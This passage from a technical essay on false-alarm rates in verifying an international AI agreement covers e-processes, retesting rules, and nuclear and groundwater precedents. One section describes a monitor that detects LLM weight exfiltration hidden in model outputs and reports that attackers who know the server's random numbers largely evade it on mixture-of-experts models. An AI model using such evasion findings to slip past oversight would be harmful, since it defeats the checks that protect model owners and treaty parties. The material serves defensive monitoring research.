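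Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo describe the same problem in *E-detectors* (2022). When the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited, the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change occurs. In the example, a violation that starts ten times later takes about 17 weeks longer to detect. If the agreement has no end date, this delay has no upper limit.

E-detectors give up the permanent promise in return for a guaranteed average run length. In effect, the gambler receives a fresh 1 to bet with every week. If L is the week's factor, the total follows the rule

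M_t = (M_(t−1) + 1) × L_t

By week t the gambler has received t in all, so at a complying site the average holdings can't exceed t. Likewise, if the gambler stops at a time that depends on the readings, the average holdings can't exceed the average number of weeks played. So if inspectors stop when the holdings reach 10,000, the average number of weeks before they stop at a complying site is at least 10,000.

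A second version keeps only the most successful starting date:

M_t = max(M_(t−1), 1) × L_t

In logarithms, this is Page's test with a slight difference in when the sum returns to zero. If the errors follow a bell curve and the bets are designed for a 100 MWh job, it also has the same allowance, k = 50 MWh. E-detectors add a guarantee that doesn't require a bell curve. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), they appear to be the first methods with a proven average run length for many problems in which nobody can specify the exact distribution.

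The general guarantee is also conservative. To guarantee an average run length of 2,600 weeks, the alarm threshold must be set at 2,600, which corresponds to 786 MWh on the scale of Page's test. With a true bell curve, about 600 MWh would be enough. The higher threshold raises the average delay for a 100 MWh job from 12 weeks to 16.

The next table returns to the simple yes-or-no bets and shows how long a 100 MWh job typically runs before an alarm.

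| Method | Job starts in week 1 | Job starts after nine years |
|---|---|---|
| E-process, all money bet from the start | 11 weeks | 185 weeks |
| E-process, shares of 1/(j(j + 1)) | 14 weeks | 58 weeks |
| E-process, equal shares for 520 weeks | 35 weeks | 35 weeks |
| E-detector, alarm at 10,000 | 35 weeks | 35 weeks |

The last two rows agree because a fixed term removes most of the conflict between the two promises. If the agreement lasts 520 weeks, an e-detector's average holdings are at most 520 whenever inspectors stop, so the chance of reaching 10,000 within the term is at most 520/10,000, or 5.2%. The e-process with equal shares has almost the same limit, 5%, for the same delay. The difference would matter only if the members extended the agreement. The e-detector would then keep its sensitivity, but its risk of a false alarm would keep growing, to as much as 26% after 50 years.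 This supports the earlier choice of a fixed ten-year term with a vote on renewal.

### Many records at once

Burr and colleagues faced the problem of many records on a small scale when they simulated a plant with 13 vessels. They ran Page's test on 14 records, one for each vessel and one for the overall balance. An alarm rule based on the highest of the 14 sums was better at detecting a loss from the input vessel alone, while a rule based on their average was better at detecting a loss spread over all the vessels. The individual records helped because the overall balance had a standard deviation of about 0.70 units a day, compared with 0.04 for the input vessel.

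Dandapanthula and Ramdas study larger numbers of records, which may change at different times or never. They first point out a problem with rules that have a finite average run length. If every site complies, anyone who waits for the first alarm and reports it will make an entirely false report, whether the alarm comes after ten weeks or 10,000. At that moment, the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate are both 1.

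They solve this by letting the permitted error grow with time. They divide the error rate by the expected length of monitoring and call the result "error over patience". Members who want an error rate of at most 5% at any moment within 520 weeks would limit this ratio to 0.05/520. Inspectors could then report at the first alarm, at the fifth, or whenever the governing body met, and the 5% limit would still hold.

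One of their two procedures extends Bonferroni's method. Each site has its own e-detector, and the alarm level for each is the number of sites divided by the permitted number of false alarms per week. For the allowance of 20 false inquiries a year, that gives 2,600, the same as before. For the 5% limit on false accusations over ten years, it gives

1,000 × 520 / 0.05 = 10.4 million

This level is very high, but steady growth can reach it fairly quickly. Suppose again that every alarm leads straight to an accusation, that errors follow a bell curve and that the bets are designed for a 100 MWh job. With a 300 MWh job, the running record would typically reach 10.4 million in about seven weeks. Under the same 5% limit, separate weekly checks, with a threshold of 521 MWh, would take more than 70 weeks on average. For a 100 MWh job, the running record would take about 32 weeks and the weekly checks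 more than a thousand years. Separate checks are faster only for large jobs. For a 500 MWh job, they would take 2.4 weeks and the running record about four.

These are the strongest figures in favor of a running record, but they hold only if the readings at complying sites have no lasting error. If the energy formula set one honest site's expected use 60 MWh too low, the holdings there would grow by about 10% a week and pass 10.4 million in roughly three years. An error of that size would barely affect a separate weekly check. An agreement should therefore let a running record lead to an accusation only after inspectors have recalibrated the site's meters and formula.

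The other procedure extends the Benjamini-Hochberg method, so the alarm level falls as more sites reach it. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 records over 400 observations, with changes of half a standard deviation and an error limit of 5%. A record raising an alarm alone had to reach a level of 800,000, but if ten raised alarms together, each had to reach only 80,000. When the changes occurred at fixed times, the procedure found more of them, and sooner, than an older cumulative-sum method adjusted to give the same protection.

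Complying countries would have the same objection to this version as to the original method. If 100 sites are violating the agreement, the guaranteed average time to the first false alarm at the other sites could be 1/101 of what it would be if everyone complied. Under the Bonferroni version, violations at other sites do not affect the guaranteed time.

Both procedures allow errors at different sites to be related, as long as each site's bet remains fair given everything inspectors know about all the sites. A one-week heat wave that affects every site at once meets this condition if nobody could have predicted it from earlier readings. A month-long heat wave violates it, because high readings across a region in the first week make high readings in the second more likely. In that case, inspectors would have to include the weather in the formula for expected use.

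The error limits also apply only to the sites under alarm at the time of the report, and a site can leave that list when its holdings fall. A governing body would probably want a permanent list of every site that had ever raised an alarm, but the limits might not cover it.

There is a limit to how fast any method can be. For independent records with bell-curve errors, Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that the shortest achievable worst-case delay is close to

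2 × ln(1/α) / μ²

where α is a very small limit on error over patience and μ is the size of the change in standard deviations. Their two procedures both achieve it. A tenfold stricter limit adds a constant number of weeks, but halving the size of the violation quadruples the delay. Better meters therefore help more than looser error limits do.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) lists recent studies on estimating when a change began after an alarm. Such an estimate would help inspectors decide which weeks of an operator's records to examine.

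### A monitor for stolen model weights

Researchers have already tested an e-process on a problem in AI verification, detecting the theft of a language model's weights. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who obtains them can run a copy. Attackers who control a server could try to send the weights out through the model's ordinary responses. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a monitor for such leaks that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

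The monitor reruns each prompt on a trusted server with the same random numbers and compares the two responses token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Rounding causes some mismatches even when the server is honest. Between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one, depending on the model, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence. The monitor also considers how much higher the trusted server scored its own token than the other one, because rounding can easily reverse a near-tie but rarely reverses a large gap.

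For each response, the monitor asks seven yes-or-no questions, one for each of seven margins: was there a mismatch at which the trusted server's preference was at least this clear? Each question has its own e-process, with the factor

1 + λ × (A − q)

where A is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and q is an upper limit on how often honest responses give a yes. The bets in the electricity example have the same form, with q at 0.1 and λ at 2. Here, the monitor chooses the size of the bet, λ, from earlier responses only. It bets nothing unless yes answers have been more frequent than q, and no single response can cut the money by more than half. The monitor averages the seven amounts and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200.

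By Ville's result, an alarm level of 200 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 0.5%. The other 0.5% covers the possibility that a value of q is too low. The researchers used 125 honest responses from each model to choose the margins and another 125 to estimate q. The guarantee holds only if the server was honest during calibration and later use involves the same kinds of prompts and the same model, hardware and software. A change in what customers ask could trigger an alarm without any theft.

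The researchers tested the monitor on four openly available models. For each model and type of attack, they formed 1,000 sequences of 250 responses by drawing repeatedly from a pool of 250. Against an attacker who didn't know the server's random numbers, the monitor raised an alarm in every sequence for all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. It raised none in the honest sequences. They also tested a rule that raised an alarm at the first token an earlier method classed as dangerous. That rule missed this attack completely and raised false alarms in at least 98% of honest sequences.

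An attacker who knew the random numbers was much harder to detect. The table shows how often the monitor raised an alarm within 250 responses at three leakage rates, all at or below a few hundredths of a bit per token.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatched | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
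| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The monitor almost always missed this attack on the last two models, which produced three to four times as many honest mismatches. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, and small rounding differences might change which part they use. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since four models are too few to separate the effect of this design from that of other differences. They add that the undetected rates might be slow enough to hinder the theft of a whole model, but small secrets could still be stolen.

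Waiting longer than 250 responses helps only if the attack produces yes answers at a rate above q, and the small calibration sample keeps q high. By the paper's formula, even a question that never received a yes in 125 honest responses gets a q of 5.6%. With 1,250 responses, q would be 0.6%. Collecting more honest responses for calibration would probably be the easiest improvement, and the expense is small compared with the loss from a stolen model. It would help less with questions that often get a yes on honest responses, which seems to be the main difficulty with the two noisier models.

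The tests produced no false alarms, but all 1,000 honest sequences for a model came from the same 250 responses, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent sequences would be. The 1% limit rests on the proof and its assumptions. The tests also don't show how the monitor reacts to a late attack, since every attack began with the first response. The monitor sets its bets using the average over the whole record, so a long honest history would slow its reaction. An e-detector that started a new record at regular intervals would avoid this but would lose the lifetime guarantee.

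The 1% limit also applies to a single monitored server. If the example agreement had one monitor at each of its 1,000 sites, the limit would allow as many as ten sites to have a false alarm eventually. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all sites to 5%, each monitor's chance of one could be only 0.005%. With that split equally as before, the alarm level would rise from 200 to 40,000, which roughly doubles the number of responses needed if the money grows at a steady rate. The calibration would also have to be more cautious. A question with no yes answers in 125 honest responses would get a q of 9.5% instead of 5.6%, and more of the slow leaks would go undetected unless inspectors collected more honest responses at every site.

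## Repeating and confirming a check before raising an alarm

Inspectors can also take a second reading wherever the first looks suspicious, and raise an alarm only if the second does too. Under this two-stage rule, the two readings count as one check. Kimpson's power monitor similarly raises an alarm only after three of five windows cross its threshold.

Let a₁ be the probability that the first reading flags a complying site, and a₂ the probability that the second reading then crosses its own threshold. The false-alarm rate of the whole check is

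α = a₁ × a₂

The detection probability is likewise d₁ × d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the same two probabilities at a site with a violation.

If the example agreement keeps a₁ at 0.001 and adds an independent second reading with a₂ at 0.01, the 520 false alarms expected over ten years become 520 flags, only about five of which lead to an alarm. For the electricity check, the thresholds are 309 MWh for the first reading and 233 MWh for the second, and the chance of catching a hidden 300 MWh job falls from 46% to 35%. A single reading with the same overall false-alarm rate, one in 100,000, would need a threshold of 426 MWh and would catch the job only 10% of the time.

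The members could instead keep the allowance of 20 false inquiries a year and use the extra readings to improve detection:

| Readings that must all cross | Threshold for each | First flags a week at complying sites | Chance of catching a 300 MWh job | Chance of catching a 400 MWh job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 336 MWh | 0.4 | 36% | 74% |
| Two | 206 MWh | 20 | 68% | 95% |
| Three | 146 MWh | 73 | 83% | 98% |

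These figures assume that errors are independent and that the job is still running at every reading. The two-reading rule's advantage is smaller if the extra reading is the next week's, because a single-reading check would also be run again that week. By the end of week two, the single-reading check would have caught the 300 MWh job 59% of the time, compared with 68% for the two-reading rule.

### Measuring everything twice

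A different approach is to repeat every measurement and average the results. In *The Use of Repeated Measurement for Decreasing the Number of False Alarms*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory study, Goldman, Stirpe and Smith (1982) proposed this for plants that hold weapons-usable nuclear material. Repetition can make a material balance more precise when better instruments aren't available. Their main point is that even a small reduction in variance (the square of the standard deviation) can sharply reduce the false-alarm rate.

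In the electricity check, with the threshold fixed at 309 MWh, cutting the variance by 10% would lower the ten-year total from 520 false alarms to about 290. Averaging two independent readings would halve the variance and leave about three false alarms, and the chance of catching the 300 MWh job would fall only from 46% to 45%. But averaging requires 520,000 extra readings over ten years, while the two-stage rule requires about 520 at complying sites.

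Arms inspectors have used averaging when they took only a few quick readings. Sandia Lab News describes how inspectors under START, the 1991 treaty on strategic arms, used neutron detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Agreement Number 24* sets out the procedure for cruise missiles and their containers. The inspectors choose up to four points, and the host country's escort takes two readings at each. The threshold is the average background count plus four times its square root, so a background of 100 gives a threshold of 140. If the counts follow the Poisson distribution, an object that emits no neutrons would exceed the threshold at a given point about 0.003% of the time. A reading above the threshold goes into the inspection report and makes the object subject to further inspection.

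### Causes that persist

Repeating the check reduces false alarms from 520 to five only if the cause of the first flag is gone by the second reading. Random meter noise and the effects of a single hot week usually are, but a badly calibrated meter or an energy formula that underestimates a new type of chip will still cause errors.

Let s be the share of false flags that have a persistent cause, and suppose such a cause always makes the second reading cross as well. Then

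α = a₁ × [s + (1 − s) × a₂]

If half of the false flags have persistent causes, α is 0.001 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01), or 0.000505. About 263 false alarms remain over the ten years instead of five. Further repeats hardly help:

| Share of false flags with a persistent cause | False alarms in ten years, one repeat | False alarms in ten years, two repeats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 |
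| 10% | 57 | 52 |
| 50% | 263 | 260 |

In practice, errors will often partly persist from one reading to the next. If the errors in the two readings follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, the second reading has about a 23% chance of confirming a false flag instead of 1%, which leaves about 120 false alarms. Averaging the readings leaves about 94 false alarms instead of three.

In Kimpson's experiment, the three-of-five rule raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If windows had crossed the threshold independently, at the 0.6% rate measured for text generation, the chance of a false alarm in that time would have been only about 1%. Windows five seconds apart may have crossed the threshold for the same reason.

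Errors that persist when a check is repeated matter most for accusations. Under the example agreement, inspectors would expect about 200 false inquiries in ten years, and the chance of any false accusation must stay below 5%. Two more independent confirmations, each with a 1% error rate, would reduce that chance to about 2%. But if one in 1,000 of the false inquiries had a cause that persisted through every repeat, the chance would be about 20%. Inspectors therefore can't meet the limit by repetition alone and also have to find out why the reading was high.

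### Repeat, change the instrument or find the cause

Rereading the same meter removes only temporary errors. A portable meter on the same supply line would also reveal a calibration fault in the first one. But the two meters would agree if the energy formula were wrong or a cooling unit were wasting power, because the site really would have used more electricity than predicted. In those cases, inspectors need evidence that doesn't depend on the formula, such as network traffic or a rerun of declared work. A National Academies Press book on airport baggage screening covers a similar range of options for reducing false alarms, from extra scans with the existing machines to mass spectrometry and X-ray diffraction.

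Drug regulators separate remeasurement from investigation most clearly. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) explains what to do when a drug sample fails a laboratory test. The supervisor first reviews the analyst's method, the calculations and the instruments, preferably before anyone discards the prepared sample. If a brief equipment fault seems likely, the laboratory can inject the same solution into the instrument again. This can provide strong evidence that the instrument caused the failure, although such faults are hard to prove. If the review finds no laboratory error, the manufacturer must also investigate production. It shouldn't attribute the result to laboratory error unless an investigation has clearly established that cause.

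*An Assessment Method to Predict the Rate of Unresolved False Alarms* (Reardon and Heaberlin, 1982) describes a computer program that modelled a similar sequence for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decades earlier. When simulated measurements suggest a loss of material, the program remeasures the material with the same or better methods, or infers the amount from neighboring parts of the plant. If the loss still appears, the program simulates a production shutdown and a complete cleanout. It counts a false alarm as unresolved only if the loss estimate is still above the threshold after the cleanout. The same statistic would be useful for a treaty, because unresolved false alarms are the ones that could lead to accusations.

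Finding the cause of a false alarm also prevents later ones. Suppose each persistent fault flags a site for ten weeks in a row. The 260 persistent false alarms would then come from 26 faults, and repairing each one after its first alarm would leave about 26 false alarms.

### The groundwater precedent

American waste regulation has the most complete published rules for retesting. Operators of landfills and hazardous-waste sites test nearby wells for signs of a leak, often for dozens of substances. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Statistical Analysis of Groundwater Monitoring Data at RCRA Facilities* (2009) gives guidance on interpreting the results (RCRA is the federal waste law). The agency recommends using two nonbinding standards together, a limit on false alarms and a minimum ability to detect leaks.

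The limit is a 10% chance of at least one false alarm among all of a site's tests in one year (the family-wise error rate). EPA chose 10% as a compromise between false alarms and missed leaks, and one year so that large and small sites would face the same risk. It recognizes that the risk is higher over a permit of five to ten years. If years are independent, the risk is 41% over five years and 65% over ten. The regulations let an operator show that a result came from natural variation or from an error in sampling, analysis or statistics.

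In one of the agency's examples, checking 20 wells for 40 substances twice a year takes 1,600 tests a year. Dividing the 10% equally among them by Bonferroni's method gives each test a false-alarm rate of 0.00625%. With only ten substances, the rate per test rises to 0.025%, so each test can detect smaller leaks. The agency therefore suggests formally testing only about 10 to 15 substances that would be reliable signs of a leak. Substances never found in the local background don't count toward the 10%, and they raise an alarm only if measurable amounts appear in two consecutive samples, which the agency suggests taking one or two months apart.

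EPA's *Part III. Detection Monitoring Tests* (2009) contains the retesting plans. Under a 1-of-m plan, a well passes if any one of up to m samples is within the limit, so an alarm requires all m to exceed it. Operators had long taken second samples to verify suspicious results. The guidance goes further by including those samples in the error calculation, which allows a lower limit for each one. If a clean sample exceeds the limit with probability ω, and a site makes r independent tests a year, the site-wide false-alarm rate is

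1 − (1 − ω^m)^r

For 200 tests and a 10% site-wide false alarm rate, the chance that a given sample falsely exceeds the limit (ω) can be 0.05% without retesting, 2.3% under a 1-of-2 plan, 8.1% under a 1-of-3 plan and 15% under a 1-of-4 plan. These retesting plans raise an alarm only if every sample exceeds the limit, whereas a modified California plan raises one if the first sample and at least two of three further samples exceed it.

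One worked example concerns a hazardous-waste site with 50 wells. Operators test each well for ten substances twice a year, which makes 1,000 tests, and the regulator allows up to two extra samples. The limit for sulfate comes from 25 background readings. On a logarithmic scale, these have a mean of 4.32 and a standard deviation of 0.376. For a 1-of-3 plan, the guidance's tables give a multiplier of 2.00, so the limit is

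4.32 + 2.00 × 0.376 = 5.072

which converts to 159.5 milligrams per liter. An alarm requires three samples in a row above that. One of the 25 background readings was 188, so a clean well could exceed the limit by chance, and retesting is what makes such a low limit workable. A 1-of-2 plan would need a multiplier of 2.75 and a limit of about 211.

The simple formula would give a multiplier of about 1.78 for the 1-of-3 plan. The tables give a higher multiplier because the operator compares all the samples with the same 25 background readings. If those readings happen to be low, every repeat is more likely to exceed the limit, so the shared background acts as a persistent cause of false alarms. The guidance raises the limit to correct for this.

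The detection standard concerns the hardest case, a rise in only one substance at one well. Over a year, the test should have at least a 55–60% chance of detecting a rise of three standard deviations, and at least an 80–85% chance for a rise of four. The agency rates the 1-of-3 plan in the sulfate example as "good" on this standard and the 1-of-2 plan as only "acceptable". In a larger example with 4,000 tests a year, a 1-of-3 plan and a plan that averages three samples both rate as good. But the 1-of-3 plan usually needs only one sample at a clean well, while averaging always needs three.

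In the example agreement, a 10% yearly false-alarm rate at each site would mean false alarms at about 100 sites a year, far more than the 20 allowed. The detection standard is easier to adopt. Even if it applied to each weekly check instead of a whole year, the two-reading electricity check would meet it, with detection rates of 68% and 95%, while the single reading would fail, with 36% and 74%.

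### Groundwater does not react to a sample

Contamination from a leak in March will often still be in the well in June, whether or not anyone has sampled it, so operators can wait long enough for a repeat sample to be independent of the first. The guidance cites advice to sample a well no more than once a quarter, because samples taken close together may come from much the same water.

A data center's operator, by contrast, may stop a hidden job on learning of the flag. Let c be the probability that the job is still running at the second reading. The detection probability becomes

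d₁ × [c × d₂ + (1 − c) × a₂]

With the two-reading electricity check, the chance of catching a 300 MWh job is 68% if the operator never stops and less than 2% if the operator always does. If operators stop half the time (c = 0.5), the chance is 35%, about the same as with a single reading. Waiting for confirmation is therefore worse than using one stricter reading if more than about half of violators would stop in time.

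Inspectors can reduce this risk by keeping the flag secret until they have the second reading. A safer method is to confirm the flag with evidence that the operator can no longer change and that dates from the same week, such as the sealed memory of a second meter or a stored copy of network traffic. This also shortens the delay. But the two readings are then less independent, since a heat wave, for example, would affect both meters, and inspectors would need to allow for that in the error rate.

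### Delay, intrusion and convenient retests

Retesting takes time, even when it is done honestly. A rule that requires three weekly readings can't raise an alarm until the third week, when a short training run may be over. A deadline can prevent an indefinite wait. The US federal regulation *Alarm resolution* (eCFR) requires certain nuclear plants to find the nature and cause of an accounting alarm within an approved period. If they don't, they must telephone the NRC, normally within 24 hours. An AI agreement could similarly require inspectors to open an inquiry whenever a second reading is late or the operator refuses it. Very large excesses could skip the second stage. Setting the threshold for this at 521 MWh would add only about one false alarm in 200 years across all the sites.

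How intrusive a two-stage check is depends on what the second stage involves. The two-reading check with a 206 MWh threshold produces about 1,020 first flags a year at complying sites, but only 20 false inquiries. Reading a meter again remotely reveals little. If inspectors examined network traffic after every flag, complying operators would face about 1,020 intrusive examinations a year, though the count of false alarms would still be 20. The agreement should count such examinations against the allowance. It could also set a higher first threshold where the second stage is intrusive. Setting a₁ at 0.001, for example, would reduce second-stage checks at complying sites to 52 a year.

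The most serious objection is that officials may keep retesting until they get the result they want. Drug regulators call one form of this "testing into compliance". Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006) describes laboratories that responded to a failed test only by testing again until the product passed. Suppose an inspectorate did this with the electricity check and left the threshold at 309 MWh. A 300 MWh job would have a 46% chance of crossing the threshold on the first reading, 10% on three readings in a row and 2% on five in a row. A hostile government could instead repeat a test until it failed. With a 1% error rate, a complying site would have a 10% chance of failing at least once in ten independent repeats.

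The groundwater plans prevent both abuses by fixing the maximum number of samples beforehand and setting the limit to match. START's rules were less consistent. The State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* reproduces the treaty's rule for measuring an object's dimensions. If the first two measurements differed by more than 1%, inspectors continued until any two agreed, however many attempts that took. Requiring agreement made abuse harder, but a party could still keep measuring until two convenient readings agreed. The rule for testing neutron detectors was stricter. It allowed a third background reading if the first two differed by more than 30% of their average, and if the third matched neither, inspectors couldn't use the equipment.

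An AI agreement would do better to follow the stricter model. It should specify in advance the number of repeats, the interval between them and the instrument, and keep every reading on record, including flags that a second reading cleared. If one site had three flags in a year and passed every retest, inspectors could see the pattern in the record and look for its cause.

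## When the real false-alarm rate differs from the stated one

All the methods so far treat α as known. In practice, someone estimates it from past readings and an assumed curve, and the estimate can be wrong in either direction. Kimpson set a power monitor to flag 5% of windows, and on another day it flagged 0.6% or fewer. An error in that direction only reduces detection somewhat. If the real rate is higher than the stated one, inspectors could go far over the false-alarm allowance before anyone knew why.

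### Why strict thresholds depend on the far tail

The electricity check's thresholds come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 MWh. Inspectors can easily test that curve near the middle, where most readings fall. But the accusation threshold, set at 521 MWh to limit the chance of any false accusation in ten years to 5%, is 5.2 standard deviations from the middle. A complying site should exceed it about once in 10 million weeks, so inspectors have no readings there to test the curve and must extrapolate from those nearer the middle.

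The table shows the effects of two modest departures from the assumed curve. In the first, the standard deviation is really 110 MWh. In the second, it is 100 MWh in most weeks but 300 MWh in one week out of 100, perhaps because of cooling faults. Those bad weeks raise the overall standard deviation only to 104 MWh.

| Threshold | False alarms in ten years, assumed curve | Standard deviation really 110 MWh | One bad week in 100 |
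|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MWh | 11,800 | 18,000 | 13,000 |
| 309 MWh | 520 | 1,290 | 1,300 |
| 521 MWh | 0.05 | 0.6 | 215 |

The bad weeks add about 10% to the number of false alarms at the lowest threshold and multiply it by more than 4,000 at the highest.

Inspectors would probably notice both problems. A thousand readings are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 4%, and with the bad weeks, a year of readings from all 1,000 sites would include about 21 above 521 MWh. Rarer causes are harder to find. A meter fault that occurs once in 100,000 site-weeks and always pushes the reading over the threshold would cause about five false alarms in ten years, roughly 100 times the permitted average. A one-year trial at all the sites would still have a 59% chance of missing it.

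### Innocent variation in reprocessing plants

Nuclear safeguards researchers have simulated this problem for solution monitoring, which tracks the liquid in a reprocessing plant's tanks. Instruments estimate the mass and volume in each tank every few minutes. Inspectors can compare how much left one tank with how much reached the next, and check that a tank loses nothing between transfers.

Earlier simulations had included only measurement errors. The researchers added variation that occurs without any theft, such as evaporation, condensation, and liquid left in the pipes after one transfer that comes out in another. They also allowed for mistakes in marking when a transfer started and stopped. The resulting errors clustered around several values instead of one. The next table shows how often innocent changes in volume exceeded limits taken from a bell curve with the same standard deviation.

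| Rate expected from the bell curve | Transfer from tank 1 to tank 2 | Transfer from tank 3 to tank 4 | Tank 1 at rest | Tank 3 at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 11% | 12% |
| 5% | 3% | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| 0.1% | Under 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

For the tanks at rest, the false-alarm rate predicted by the bell curve was nearly right at 10% but too low by a factor of four or five at 0.1%. For transfers between the first two tanks, the bell curve erred on the safe side. The 0.2% figure for those transfers is doubtful, because the study also reports that only 0.1% of them exceeded 2.98 standard deviations, a threshold below the bell curve's limit.

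Wider limits would restore the intended rate but reduce detection. The limit for tank 3 at rest would have to move from 3.00 to 4.24 standard deviations to bring its false-alarm rate back to 0.1%. A proportional change to the electricity check would raise its threshold from 309 to 437 MWh and cut the weekly chance of detecting a hidden 300 MWh job from 46% to 9%. The size of the variation matters as well as its shape. Real plant data suggest that differences between tanks have a standard deviation 5 to 10 times the international target, so a loss must be 5 to 10 times as large to stand out equally well.

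The researchers found no general rule for when a bell curve is safe, so they recommend setting the limits for each tank from its own records. About 100 past events per tank were enough in their tests, and 30 were too few. But those tests allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm over 30 events, and a much lower chance would require far more data. Data centers also differ in climate, cooling and equipment. If inspectors needed 100 weekly readings from each one, they would wait almost two years before setting its threshold.

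### How many clean checks support a claim

Suppose a trial makes n independent checks on parties known to be complying, and the true false-alarm rate is p. The chance of no false alarms is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If each clean check has a small probability p of a false alarm, the chance of no false alarms in n independent checks is about e^(−np). This equals 5% when np is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. If p were larger than 3/n, a trial of n checks would have less than a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. So if n clean checks produce none, we can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

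Inspectors would need about 31 million clean checks to support the false-alarm rate of 9.6 × 10^-8 behind the accusation threshold, which would take 600 years at 1,000 checks a week. The rate allowed for inquiries, one false alarm in 2,600 checks, is much easier to test. It would take about 7,800 clean checks, or about eight weeks across all the sites.

A trial that permits no false alarms will also reject many good systems. *False Alarm Testing for Radiation Detection Systems* (Leber and Pibida, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, explains how to plan a fairer one. Its main example is a detector that scans vehicles or people, for which a common standard allows at most one false alarm per 1,000 scans. Testers assume the detector is bad and look for evidence that it is good. The buyer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad detector, and the maker's risk is the chance of rejecting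 a good one. Each plan below keeps the buyer's risk at or below 5%. The last column is calculated for a good detector with half the permitted false-alarm rate.

| False alarms allowed in the trial | Clean scans needed | Chance that the good detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% |
| 10 | 16,959 | 77% |

Leber and Pibida insist that testers fix both the number of scans and the number of allowed alarms before they start, so nobody can extend a failed trial until the detector passes. They also say that a failed trial shows only that there wasn't enough evidence for the detector, not that the detector is bad. They demand proof of a low false-alarm rate because of alarm fatigue. Researchers have attributed deaths of hospital patients to staff who had stopped responding to alarms.

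A plan that allowed ten false alarms would need about 44 weeks of inquiries under the example agreement. After that, the inspectorate could keep testing the rate using data from its normal work. If errors are independent and the true average is 20 false inquiries a year, the chance of 29 or more in a year is about 3%. If the average had doubled to 40, that chance would be about 97%.

Inspectors cannot test the false-accusation rate in this way. They could test each later stage separately, and 299 trials without an error would support a 1% error rate for one confirmation. But multiplying the rates of several stages assumes that the stages err independently. To test the whole sequence directly, inspectors would need to see about 12,000 false inquiries end without an accusation, which at 20 a year would again take 600 years. The 5% limit on false accusations therefore depends partly on engineers'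 understanding of what could go wrong. An e-process eases this problem because its bets can rely on a moderate rate that ordinary trials can test, such as 10% of readings exceeding 128 MWh.

### Honest reruns that fail

Verification of AI models provides a real example of a threshold set from data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tested a rerun check on two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They generated responses of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts and scored how likely each token was to come from an honest run with the same random numbers. They set thresholds from honest traffic, and report their main result, for the largest model, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. (The abstract omits the percent sign, which would make the rate 100 times as high.)

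That rate applies to each token. If errors were independent, an honest 500-token response would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one flagged token, and a server producing a billion tokens a day would have 100,000 flagged tokens a day.

The scores were poorly calibrated. In the experiments with the largest model, about 0.1% of correctly generated tokens received the most suspicious score possible. Any threshold that flagged tokens on this score alone would therefore have flagged at least 0.1% of honest ones, ten times the reported rate. Rinberg and colleagues added a second test, classing a token as dangerous only if it also ranked low in the model's ranking of possible tokens before any randomness was applied.

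Rounding differences make some honest tokens look suspicious, and caching and other time-saving methods add to these differences. The check also flags software bugs. Rinberg and colleagues consider this an advantage because a company wants to find its bugs, but under a treaty, an alarm caused by a bug at a complying site is a false alarm.

*DiFR* describes one such bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and systematically kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens. It also cites an evaluation of companies serving the Kimi K2 model, some of which matched a reference version only 61–72% of the time on a rough measure of tool use. If those companies had declared they were running the standard model, inspectors might have suspected all of them.

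### Chips that compute wrongly

A chip can also return a wrong answer without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, looked for it in training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In 35 million GPU-hours, they found 18 incidents on 13 faulty chips, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure in training. At that rate of incidents, a site with 100,000 such chips would have one about every 19 hours.

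Figures from other companies are broadly similar. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one incident every week or two while training Gemini. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, so its rate was roughly one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Meta counted only corruption that stopped the job, which probably explains why its rate was lower.

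A rerun check would detect an incident only if it happened to select the affected piece of work. Repeating the check on trusted hardware wouldn't then clear the operator, because the hardware would give the right answer every time and the operator's record would still be wrong. A rerun on the operator's own chip might not reproduce the error either. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a faulty chip, and only one run went wrong. If the chip gives the right answer when rerun, inspectors could suspect the operator of falsifying the record.

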